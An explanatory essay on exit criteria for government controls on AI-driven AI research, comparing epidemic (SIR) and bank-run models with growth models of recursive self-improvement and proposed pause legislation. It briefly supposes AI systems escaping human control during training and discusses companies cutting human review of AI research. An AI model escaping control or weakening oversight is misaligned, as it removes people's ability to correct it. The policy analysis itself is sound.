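# Why warnings about AI acceleration have no natural end point, unlike pandemics and financial crises

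## The argument and what it claims

AI companies now use AI systems for much of the work of building the next ones. Some lawmakers and some of the companies think governments may one day have to slow or stop this work because people can no longer keep up with it. Suppose a government sets a threshold in advance and restricts the research when its experts report that the threshold has been passed. Some months later, the companies ask it to lift the restriction. What would have to be true for the government to agree?

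Emergency measures against an epidemic or a bank run are usually expected to end when the emergency does. Infections fall or depositors stop queuing, and the government gives up its special powers. One argument holds that restrictions on AI would not end this way. Once a company has built a system that can do research, it still has that system the next year and can use it to build a better one. A government that waited for the danger to pass would wait for ever, so it would need some other reason to lift its restriction.

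Nobody seems to have written out this argument in one place. The closest work is probably Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). It starts by noting that it is unclear what should decide when limits on AI development relax, then searches existing international agreements for possible conditions.

### The terms

AI-driven AI research is research and engineering on AI systems, done largely by AI systems. @IT's *AI開発の進化なのに人類滅亡にもつながり得る「再帰的自己改善」とは*, a Japanese explainer from September 2026, describes it in three stages. In the first, AI assists by writing code and analysing results, while people set the goals and check the work. In the second, AI systems run the research process on a question that people have chosen. They propose a hypothesis, write and run the experiment, judge the result and plan the next one. In the third, AI systems also choose the direction of research,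 and each improved system takes over the development of its successor.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term recursive self-improvement for the far end of this scale, where a system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. By that definition it has not happened yet. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but people still chose most of the problems to work on. @IT reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement was already starting across the industry. He was using the term more loosely, to mean the growing part that AI systems play in building the next ones.

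The choice of definition could matter in law. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), would ban recursively self-improving models until federal guardrails exist and an agency approves. Such a ban might cover work that companies do today if the law followed Amodei's usage, but it would cover nothing yet under the June definition.

An acceleration warning is an official signal that AI-driven AI research has passed a mark that officials chose beforehand. A control is a restriction that a government imposes because of the warning, such as a cap on the computation used to train a model, a waiting period or a halt. The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in a House committee since July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), would create a power of roughly this kind. According to the sponsor's summary, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or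 restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk (Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026).

An exit criterion is the stated condition under which a government relaxes or lifts a control. Emergency law tends to give little detail on such criteria. A law post from Temple University argues that constitutions give far more attention to how a government declares an emergency than to how it must end. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, found that most of that state's emergency statutes state or imply that the powers end with the emergency, and that many let the executive branch decide when that is. Under one Michigan act, since repealed, orders ended on a "declaration by the governor that the emergency no longer exists". Such a loose criterion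 can work tolerably well if the public can see case counts falling and the governor would look foolish denying it.

Some officials already apply the general emergency template to AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how China's Emergency Response Law divides an emergency into preparedness, warning, response and finally rehabilitation. It reports that TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has adopted such a framework for AI emergencies, following its use in natural disasters and public health incidents. Rehabilitation makes sense after a flood, an outbreak or a single AI accident, but it is harder to say what it would mean for a capability that companies still possess.

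### Level, rate and acceleration

A savings account shows the difference between a stock and a flow. The balance is a stock, an amount that has accumulated. The interest the bank pays each year is a flow, an amount per unit of time. If the bank stops paying interest, the flow drops to zero but the balance stays the same. A bigger balance also earns more interest. AI capability resembles the balance, and the pace of AI progress resembles the interest. New infections per day in a pandemic and withdrawals per day in a financial crisis are also flows.

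A warning about AI can therefore concern the level of capability, the rate at which it grows, or a change in that rate. Anthropic gives a figure for each, using a measure from the research organisation METR. The measure is the length of task that a system completes about half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. The level in early 2026 was about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. Task length has been doubling roughly every four months, a rate of eightfold growth in a year. The acceleration is the change from the earlier rate, which was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold growth in a year.

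(An account at a fixed 5% also pays out more money each year than the year before. Acceleration has to mean a rise in the percentage, as when the bank goes from 5% to 8%. Otherwise all steady exponential growth would count as acceleration, and the warning would never be off.)

The three readings differ when progress slows. If the doubling time went back to seven months, a warning about acceleration would no longer apply, though task length would still more than triple every year. If progress stopped altogether, a warning about the rate would no longer apply either, but systems that can do 12-hour tasks would still be in use. Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stop, but expects major changes in the world even if capabilities stayed at their present level. It points out that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a cyber-defence effort, its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand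 serious software vulnerabilities, faster than people could patch them.

Whether a warning has a natural end depends largely on whether it is about the level of AI capability or the rate at which it grows. The level stays up unless something is lost, but the rate can fall on its own, and a warning about "acceleration" sounds like a warning about the rate. Anyone who claims that such warnings have no natural end has to show either that the government is really worried about the level, or that the rate will not fall for long.

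A halt on AI-driven research slows progress for as long as companies obey it, so a low rate of progress during the halt is poor evidence of what the rate would be afterwards.

### The four steps, and what would refute them

With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Epidemics and bank panics are self-limiting hazards. Their own course uses up what drives them: people who can still catch the disease, deposits that customers can still withdraw.
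2. AI capabilities persist, and they help to produce further capabilities.
3. An exit criterion that waits for the hazard to recede is therefore never met.
4. A government must therefore end its controls on other grounds: safeguards have matured, verification has become possible, or its threat model has changed.

A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that lowers the harm a given level of capability can do. Verification means that someone other than the company or country concerned checks whether it is obeying the control, or whether its safeguards work. A threat model is a stated account of who or what could cause which harm, and by what steps. For instance, a government might impose a halt because it fears that AI systems will escape human control during training, and later learn that they cannot escape in the way it feared.

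The claim about epidemics and panics is that they end on their own and that governments then lift their measures because the danger has passed. It would fail if most outbreaks and panics stop because of an intervention, such as a vaccine or a guarantee, or if many never stop and people learn to live with them. It would also be much less useful if the hazards do end on their own but governments lift their measures for other reasons, such as cost or public impatience. In that case, the end of the emergency would not explain why controls end, and AI would be less of an exception than it looks.

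The claim about AI capabilities has two parts, and either could be wrong without the other. To refute the part about persistence, someone would have to show capabilities disappearing, for example because companies delete models or find them too expensive to run. Every copy would have to be deleted or go unused, and the knowledge of how to train a replacement would have to be lost too, which seems unlikely to happen by accident.

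The other half, that AI capabilities help produce further capabilities, is more open to dispute. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends it by arguing that each new frontier model, even one that a company uses only internally, speeds up work on the next, so going from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous capabilities takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. The post concludes that a defector needs less time to cover the remaining distance if a pause begins at a higher level of capability.

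That picture could be wrong if the difficulty of finding further gains grows faster than AI systems' ability to find them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this balance as a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the number epidemiologists use for how many people each infected person infects. Above a critical boundary, a small improvement in research ability raises research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, and progress amplifies itself. Below it, AI still speeds research up, but only as any better tool would. On this account, self-amplification does not begin at a particular level of intelligence, so a warning about it is closer to a warning about rates.

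Evidence that the number stays below the boundary would refute the strong version of the claim. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study of researchers at leading companies and others who have published on the subject, finds that they disagree about whether recursive improvement is possible and, if so, when. It also reports that many in the field reject the idea of an intelligence explosion. But weak feedback would only slow the growth of the stock, and the existing capability would remain.

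The argument looks weakest in the step from there to "never met", even if the warning was about the level of capability. A lasting capability does not necessarily mean a lasting hazard, because harm also depends on who can use the capability and how well everyone else is prepared. Once programmers have patched the vulnerabilities that a model found, an attacker with an equally capable model has fewer left to exploit. The strength of this objection depends on how much of that adaptation happens without special effort. If it takes none, the hazard would recede while capability stood still, and a government could wait for that to happen. If people have to work at it, the patching counts as a safeguard and supports the argument's conclusion.

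The conclusion would be refuted by a single control on a lasting hazard that ended sensibly on none of the three grounds. One possible counterexample is a control with a set end date. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked in 2023 for a six-month pause, which would have expired whatever the state of the safeguards. Another is a control that rivals abroad ignore. The government that imposed it may decide that it only hands them the lead, and drop it although the danger is undiminished. Because controls can end in both ways, it seems fairer to read the conclusion as a claim about what would make lifting a control safe than as a forecast of what will lead governments to lift it. The argument also does not show that safeguards or verification will ever be good enough. If they never are, it implies that a government must either keep the control permanently or lift it unsafely.

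### A question that Anthropic raised and left open

The question of when to end a pause is older than the current proposals. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of an earlier debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, listed it among the main points of disagreement. The question became more pressing when a leading developer took it up.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI development, so that social institutions and alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) can keep up. It expected to join a pause if other developers at or near the frontier also verifiably stopped. Several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, but training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic added that nobody would find a pause credible unless its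 terms settled how it starts, how it ends and who decides both, but the company proposed no such terms itself.

Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, criticized the company's call for a pause in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, a commentary that Channel NewsAsia first ran on 22 June 2026. Hahn asks, "a pause toward what, exactly?" He wants to know what alignment research must achieve before development can safely resume, how well people must understand how the systems work internally, which institutions must exist, and who would verify them. Without such conditions, he argues, a pause only postpones the problem. He adds that nuclear arms control managed deployment through treaties and inspections that took decades to build, and never paused physics research.

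Hahn overstates what Anthropic asked for. He writes that the company called for a worldwide pause, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, similarly writes that it urged an industry-wide one. In its report, Anthropic asked for the option to pause and attached conditions. Hahn and Nolan also point to the company's confidential filing for a stock-market listing shortly before. The filing may bear on its motives, but a pause would need an exit criterion regardless of who proposed it.

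Hahn is right on the main point, that the report specifies no trigger, no condition for lifting and no judge. It does give a purpose, which departs from the epidemic model. Anthropic wants time for institutions and alignment research to keep up with AI capabilities, and does not suggest waiting for those capabilities to subside. Each of Hahn's own questions is likewise about how good some safeguard or institution has to be. Some legislators have taken a similar approach. The pause that Sanders and Casar propose in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would last until a new regulator is running and has set its rules. But AI capabilities change along with the institutions and research meant to keep up with them, and Anthropic gave no measure by which an outsider could tell that the slower side had caught up.

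## What models of epidemics and bank runs say about how they stop

Two standard models show precisely how an epidemic or a bank panic uses up what drives it, how much damage it does first, and what to expect if a government interrupts it halfway.

### An epidemic runs short of people to infect

Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, showed that an epidemic can end while some people are still susceptible and the germ has not weakened. People had commonly explained the end of an outbreak by saying that nobody susceptible was left or that the germ had grown weaker.

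The simplest version of their theory, the SIR model, splits a population into three fractions. S is the share of people who are still susceptible, I is the share who are infected and can pass the disease on, and R is the share who have recovered and are immune. (People who die of the disease also count under R, since they no longer infect anyone.) Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model*, write the model in modern notation:

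- dS/dt = −βSI
- dI/dt = βSI − γI
- dR/dt = γI

The term βSI is the flow of new infections. It depends on both S and I because a susceptible person has to meet an infected one, and β measures how readily the disease passes between them. The term γI is the flow of recoveries. If people stay infected for ten days on average, γ is one tenth per day. Dividing β by γ gives R0, the basic reproduction number, which is how many people one case infects when everyone else is susceptible.

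The middle equation, rewritten as dI/dt = (βS − γ)I, shows when the epidemic turns. Infections grow while βS is larger than γ and shrink once S falls below γ/β, which is 1/R0. With an R0 of 3, an infected person passes the disease to three others if all of them are susceptible. If two of the three are immune, the infected person passes it to only one, and the number of cases stops growing even though the germ is as infectious as it was at the start.

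If R0 is 3, infections peak when S falls to 1/3, by which time 67% of the population have caught the disease. Nguyen and colleagues derive from the equations that S + I − (1/R0) ln S stays constant throughout the epidemic. It equals 1 at the outset, when almost everyone is susceptible and almost nobody is infected. Putting in S = 1/3 therefore gives I = 1 − 1/3 + (1/3) ln(1/3), or about 0.30. So 30% of the population are infected at the peak, and another 37% have already recovered.

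The same quantity gives the total share of people infected. When the epidemic is over, I is zero, and the share of people who escaped infection satisfies S = e^(−3(1 − S)). The solution is about 0.06, so 94% of the population eventually catch the disease. Epidemiologists call the infections after the peak overshoot, and here they amount to 27% of the population. Each case after the peak infects fewer than one other person on average, but so many people are infected at once that many more infections follow.

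### The unaided end comes after most of the harm

In this example, seven in ten infections come before the epidemic starts to decline. If a government waited for it to subside by itself, nearly everyone would catch the disease. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) simulated an uncontrolled COVID-19 epidemic in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, the Imperial College modelling that informed British policy in March 2020. With an R0 of 2.4 and no change in anyone's behaviour, they expected 81% of people in Great Britain and the United States to catch the virus. About 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, and the need for critical care beds would peak at more than thirty times the supply. Their simulation placed people in households, schools and workplaces. The basic SIR model, which leaves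 out that structure, gives a total of 88% infected for the same R0.

The simple model assumes that people carry on as usual during an epidemic, which Ferguson and colleagues thought unlikely. *The Complex Interplay Between Risk Tolerance and the Spread of Infectious Diseases* (2024) adds people who protect themselves when they see infections rising. If they react strongly enough, the overshoot disappears and the epidemic ends with the susceptible share at 1/R0. For an R0 of 3, 67% of the population still catch the disease. Contact patterns also matter. According to *Modelling the spread of two successive SIR epidemics on a configuration model* (2024), on some contact networks a first outbreak can protect a population with fewer immune people than random vaccination would need.

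Real outbreaks fit the model loosely. Kermack and McKendrick compared their curve with weekly plague deaths on the island of Bombay in 1905 and 1906. Deaths rose to a peak and fell roughly as the model predicts, but they cautioned that none of their assumptions strictly held there.

A more recent test is the first COVID-19 wave in Manaus, Brazil, which met few restrictions. Nguyen and colleagues estimated R0 there at about 2.3, for which the model predicts an overshoot of 29%. The figure from antibody data was 30%, and they concluded that a simple SIR model describes the wave fairly well. But the model also predicts that infections should peak once 57% of people have caught the virus, and in the same data they peaked at 36%. Unless the estimates are off, infections began to fall well before there were few enough susceptible people to explain it, so something else probably helped, such as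 caution or uneven contact between groups. The wave also ended less clearly than in the model, with the reproduction number hovering around 1 until mid-August and then rising again.

### Why a suppressed epidemic comes back

If a government suppresses an epidemic early, most people are still susceptible afterwards. Suppose again that R0 is 3, and that a lockdown begins when 10% of the population have caught the disease and lasts until hardly any cases remain. S is then about 0.9, far above 1/3. If the government lifts the lockdown and a few infected people arrive from elsewhere, each of them infects 2.7 others at first. The lockdown delays the epidemic but prevents very few infections, because 92% of the population will have had the disease by the end of the second epidemic, compared with 94% if there had been no lockdown.

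Fung, Antia and Handel (2012) studied this problem in *How to Minimize the Attack Rate during Multiple Influenza Outbreaks* by simulating two influenza outbreaks, with control measures possible only during the first. They found that too much control can be as bad as too little. The best temporary measure lets the susceptible share fall to the threshold and then stops the disease, which in the example would limit total infections to 67% of the population. *Ethical dilemma arises from optimizing interventions for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* describes one way to attempt this, a short, intense lockdown near the peak. It would spare the 27% who otherwise catch the disease during the overshoot. But two thirds of the population would still catch it, which few governments would accept for a dangerous disease if they had any hope of a vaccine.

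Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London concluded that suppression would have to last until a vaccine was available, potentially 18 months or more, because they expected transmission to rebound quickly if the government relaxed its measures. They also predicted that the more successful a temporary suppression was, the larger the later epidemic would be without vaccination. *The Impact of Contact Structure and Mixing on Control Measures* notes that even New York, after a large epidemic, was still well below the level of immunity that the simple model requires.

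Kermack and McKendrick warned that if a population keeps growing while its epidemic threshold stays the same, the longer an epidemic is delayed, the more destructive it will be.

Low case numbers during a lockdown are therefore a poor criterion for ending it. They are good evidence that the lockdown is working, but poor evidence of what will happen without it. Slow AI progress during a halt would have the same limitation. Officials need to know the stock of immune people, which vaccination builds up with much less illness and death than infection does. So the criterion for ending suppression was the arrival of a safeguard, in this case a vaccine. According to the argument about AI, the arrival of a safeguard is one of the grounds on which governments would have to rely because AI is unlike an epidemic.

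### Epidemics that never quite end

The SIR model assumes that one infection makes a person permanently immune. *The Interaction of Natural and Vaccine-Induced Immunity with Social Distancing* uses the virus that causes COVID-19 to compare this model with one in which immunity wanes. If immunity is permanent, infections decline to zero after one intense wave. If it wanes, recovered people become susceptible again and the disease can keep spreading.

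In the earlier example, suppose instead that people stay infected for ten days and immune for a year on average, with R0 still 3. The model then has a steady state in which a third of the population is susceptible at any time and each case infects exactly one other person. The other two thirds divide between infected and immune in proportion to the time people spend in each condition, 10 days and 365 days, so about 1.8% of the population is infected on any given day. New infections each year equal about 65% of the population.

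The first step of the argument, that epidemics use up the supply of susceptible people, fails for a disease in which people become susceptible as fast as others catch it. A government that kept its emergency measures until infections stopped would never lift them. Officials would have to decide what level of illness they can accept, or find a better vaccine.

Infections may also approach a steady state through repeated waves. *Combining predictive models with future change scenarios can produce credible forecasts* modelled COVID-19 with immunity lasting one, two and a half or five years. Longer immunity produced smaller waves with longer gaps between them. In the worst case considered in *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 with waning immunity in the UK population* (Crellen, Pi and colleagues, 2021), most people lost their immunity after an average of three months, and the end of lockdown led to a second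 peak in winter 2020, with up to 387,000 people infectious on a single day. Kermack and McKendrick had already studied lasting disease in *Contributions to the mathematical theory of epidemics--II* (1932). For constant rates of infection and recovery, they found that the steady states were stable in every case but one, where a disturbance set off regular oscillations.

New variants can restart an epidemic even if immunity does not wane. A variant that evades existing immunity makes recovered people susceptible again. One that only spreads more easily raises R0, which lowers the threshold, the share of susceptible people at which infections begin to fall. Kermack and McKendrick calculated that in a population exactly at the threshold, a small rise in infectiousness causes an epidemic about twice as large as the difference between the old and new thresholds. If R0 is 3 and rises by 5%, roughly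 3% of the population catch the disease.

A population well below the threshold is much safer from another outbreak. After the unrestrained epidemic in the example, only 6% of people are still susceptible, and R0 would have to reach about 17 before infections could grow again. The overshoot therefore gives some protection against later variants, but many more people are infected. A lockdown that avoids the overshoot completely leaves the population without this protection.

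### A bank run in numbers

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed that a run can ruin a sound bank just because each depositor thinks the others are about to withdraw. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives a numerical example.

A hundred people each deposit 1 in a bank. The bank puts the 100 into an asset, such as long-term loans, that doubles in value if the bank holds it to the end but sells for only its original value before then. Twenty-five of the depositors will need their money early. Nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and the bank cannot check whether a person's need is real. The bank promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and 1.813 to anyone who waits.

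If only those 25 people withdraw early, the bank can keep both promises. It liquidates 32 of its 100 to pay them, the remaining 68 grow to 136, and the 75 patient depositors get 1.813 each. On average a depositor receives 1.68, a little less than the 1.75 from holding the asset directly. Cautious people accept this because they lose less if they turn out to need the money early.

Each extra early withdrawal leaves less for the people who wait.

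| Early withdrawals | Left for each depositor who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.81 |
| 40 | 1.63 |
| 56 | 1.29 |
| 57 | 1.26 |
| 70 | 0.69 |
| 78 | 0.01 |

Once more than 56.25% of deposits are withdrawn, which here means 57 withdrawals, waiting pays less than the 1.28 available immediately. A patient depositor who expects that many withdrawals does better to withdraw too, and since the other patient depositors are in the same position, all 100 depositors try to withdraw. The bank serves them in order and has 100 to pay out, which is enough for 78 people (78 × 1.28 = 99.84). The other 22 get practically nothing. Together the depositors receive 100, compared with 168 without the run.

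Only a large shift in expectations can start a run. A patient depositor who expects 27 withdrawals, for example, will still wait. Diamond suggests that a newspaper story saying the bank is doing badly could cause such a shift. The story can start a run even if many readers know it is false, because they may expect other people to act on it.

### How a run ends

If nobody intervenes, the run ends when the bank runs out of money. Most of the harm has happened by then, as it has when an epidemic ends without intervention. The bank has called in its loans early, its borrowers have had to interrupt production, and 22 people have lost their savings.

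The bank can also suspend withdrawals. If it will serve only 25 people early, everyone who waits gets 1.813 regardless of how many others try to withdraw, so patient depositors have no reason to run. Diamond and Dybvig showed that any cut-off between 25% and about 56% of deposits removes the incentive to run. In the model, the bank never has to suspend withdrawals as long as depositors believe it would. In practice, the number of people who need cash varies, and a bank that stops at 25 when 30 people need their money turns five of them away.

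Suspending withdrawals resembles a lockdown, but the delay helps a bank more. People remain susceptible during a lockdown, so extending it achieves little unless a vaccine is on its way. The bank's asset, however, matures while withdrawals are suspended, so the bank can pay everyone what it promised when it reopens. This works only if the asset is sound, as Diamond and Dybvig assumed. If the loans have gone bad, depositors are right to want their money out, and the suspension only postpones the run. A pause in AI research could likewise help or only cause delay, depending on whether anything useful develops during it.

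Deposit insurance can prevent a run altogether. The government promises that depositors will receive what the bank owes them no matter how many withdraw. Nobody then gains by running, so no run starts and the government does not have to pay. People believe the promise because a government can raise taxes to honour it, whereas a private insurer would have to hold large reserves. A central bank that lends to banks in trouble can do much the same. But Diamond and Dybvig considered such lending less dependable if the central bank is free to refuse, as they thought the Federal Reserve had too often done in the 1930s.

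Chicago Booth's *Bank runs aren't madness* explains that deposit insurance lets a bank take excessive risks without setting off a run, because its depositors feel safe. Diamond and Dybvig expected that a government that offered such insurance would also have to regulate the banks.

The model may also misdescribe some historical panics. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites an argument that the American bank run of 1933 was a run on the dollar. On this account, people feared that Roosevelt would devalue the currency once he took office, so they withdrew money from banks they thought sound in order to get gold, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was running out of it. If that is right, a promise to repay depositors in dollars would have done little to calm them.

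### What each model uses up

An SIR epidemic uses up susceptible people, and a bank run uses up runnable claims, meaning deposits that people can still turn into cash. Both supplies can be replenished, because immunity can wane and people can open new accounts. AI capability has no obvious counterpart, since running a system does not make it less capable. However, growth models of AI research include an input that may become scarce, namely good ideas that are still easy to find.

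A guarantee stops a run without reducing the deposits that could be withdrawn in another one. The bank still holds loans that it cannot sell quickly at a good price, and its customers can still ask for their money at any time. Diamond and Dybvig proved that a run is possible whenever the bank pays more than 1 for each 1 deposited and withdrawn early. If it pays exactly 1, a run is impossible, but customers do no better than if they had held the asset themselves. The risk of a run therefore lasts as long as banks offer depositors any advantage over holding the asset, and the guarantee must last as long.

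The guarantee is therefore a safeguard, like a vaccine, rather than a natural end to the run. Once it is in force, the government has good reason to let banks pay out again, but no similar reason to withdraw the guarantee when the queues have gone, because without it another alarming newspaper story could bring them back.

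## What growth models say about AI that improves AI

AI research may run short of ideas that are easy to find, much as an epidemic runs short of people to infect. Growth models compare the effect of that shortage with the effect of AI systems' growing ability to look for harder ideas.

### A model with one feedback loop

Let I stand for all the research work that people and AI systems have done so far, and A for the capability of the best AI system. The simplest model has two equations:

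- A = I^r
- dI/dt = A

In this model, AI capability equals I^r, where I is the accumulated research work and r determines how much capability rises as work accumulates. AI systems do all the research, so new work arrives at a rate equal to their capability, which gives dI/dt = I^r.

The exponent r is the number of times capability doubles when accumulated work doubles once. If r is 1.2, doubling the work multiplies capability by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. If r is 0.7, doubling the work multiplies it by only about 1.6, because the remaining ideas take more effort to find.

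To double capability, accumulated work has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the last. But the AI systems doing that work are twice as productive, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. With r = 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes equally long. With r = 0.7, each takes 1.35 times as long as the last, and with r = 1.2, 0.89 times as long.

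Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months.

| Doubling | Months at r = 0.7 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 10.9 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 14.6 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Total | 59 | 30 | 24 |

Capability ends at 32 times its starting value in all three columns. At r = 0.7, the fifth doubling takes more than three times as long as the first, but capability rises nearly five times as much per month during it, because the lower percentage growth applies to a much higher level of capability. Officials who watched only the growth rate might think the emergency was over.

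The value of r can also change. If it starts at 1.2 and drops to 0.7 once researchers have used up the easier ideas, each doubling takes less time at first and then more. Acceleration then ends naturally, but the capability gained by that point remains.

Capability persists in this model by assumption, because the model has no term that could lower A. With r below 1, AI research in the model keeps adding capability at a slower percentage rate, whereas an epidemic with an R0 below 1 dies out.

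### Estimates of r

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on estimates of r that Ho and Whitfill made from the history of three subfields of AI research. Its many authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration once AI systems do all the research. The 90% intervals are much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes values below 1.

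The central estimates may be too high because they come from years when companies were rapidly increasing the computation they used for training, and some of what looks like better software may have needed that computation to work. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. The estimates may also be too low, because most leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the researchers who published papers, which could bias their result either way.

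Chan and colleagues calculate that, at these values, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about 17 months of full automation. They use a slightly more general model in which r is λ divided by β. λ describes how much research speeds up when more researchers work at once, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Their average λ is 1.4, so doubling the workforce would make research 2.6 times as fast. That seems odd because, as Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, since researchers duplicate each other's work. The simple model above, which has a λ of 1, gives 23 months with the same r of about 1.4 and the same starting pace. Lowering r to 1.2 in that model gives 37 months, so the uncertainty about r matters more here than the odd λ.

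Forethought, a research organisation, had earlier reached a similar view in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI systems took over AI research. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Forethought estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. Both percentages are judgements about what better software could achieve by itself, but a year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which came from software and computation together.

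All these estimates describe a future in which AI systems do all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look at the present, when they do only part of it. They ask whether AI systems could keep progress accelerating with no growth in the number of human researchers, the supply of chips or any other outside input. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

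- how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort, which is r
- how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency
- how much research effort rises with capability

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. The estimate for r is about 1, since efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The condition then holds if one extra point of capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results on one scale, makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

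Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that is a gain of 9% per point. At that rate, the loop has a little over half the strength it would need. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the effect per point to be growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

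The conclusion depends heavily on the value of r. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency across all of AI development rises tenfold a year. If research effort still only triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to roughly 7%, which is below the 9% from Anthropic's engineers. But technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of at most a factor of two, or a little over 4% per point, which would still fall short of the threshold. Research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold lately, which would lower r again. The best reading seems to be that the threshold has not yet been reached, though this is not a safe conclusion. Two of the economists say in a note for METR (2026) that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

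Chan and colleagues agree that AI companies have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not an independent estimate.

If the verdict is right, current progress still depends on companies hiring more people and buying more chips. Progress would gradually slow if they stopped, and a warning about its rate might then end without government action.

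### What could slow the loop

**Compute.** Researchers need computation to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. If experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot set off an explosion. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way. Small experiments may be a poor guide to large systems, but researchers might learn to extrapolate from them better.

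**Time.** A large training run can take three months or more. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that it determines how explosive growth can become. At r = 1.2, the doubling times in the table shrink so quickly that, under the formula, capability reaches infinity after 55 months. Ord proves that capability cannot reach infinity in a finite time if there is any minimum generation time, however much each generation improves on the last. He thinks such a minimum is very likely.

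Ord describes a plausible course in which capability first grows at the steady percentage rate that human researchers can manage. The rate then climbs as AI systems take over the work, until the generation time cannot get any shorter. Capability continues to grow at that high, steady rate and finally levels off near some ceiling. Acceleration therefore ends when capability is growing at its highest percentage rate, so a government that lifted its controls because acceleration had stopped would do so at about the worst moment. The later plateau would be a better time in one respect, because capability would no longer be growing, but it would then be at its highest level.

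(Whether progress counts as accelerating can also depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale. Elo is a logarithm, however, and Ord notes that the same improvement is exponential if one looks at the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A government that wants to issue acceleration warnings would have to choose a scale beforehand.)

**Human review.** If human checks take a tenth of the time in each research cycle, research can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI systems do everything else instantly. But a company can check less whenever it wants to move faster, while it can't simply end a shortage of chips. Chan and colleagues warn that people who take less part in the research lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice problems. Human review slows the loop only while companies maintain it, and competition gives them a reason to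 cut it.

AI systems may be good at only some parts of the work. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for example, AI systems can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to produce growth spurts, which end once the parts that AI cannot improve limit overall progress. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to a robot that helps to pick apples, and notes that many observers think the agents have taken only the low-hanging fruit so far.

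A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible provides some evidence for this. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, and that METR put the human effort at roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then let six AI models start from the March 2026 record and spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions. However, the record was already highly optimised, so the test is weak evidence of how the models would do in an area where easy improvements remain.

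### Capability under a compute cap

Suppose a treaty caps every training run at 10^24 operations, a figure from one actual proposal. The treaty would not limit how much a company gets out of that computation. Finke assumes a similar cap and expects progress to continue under it, because training data and algorithms would still improve.

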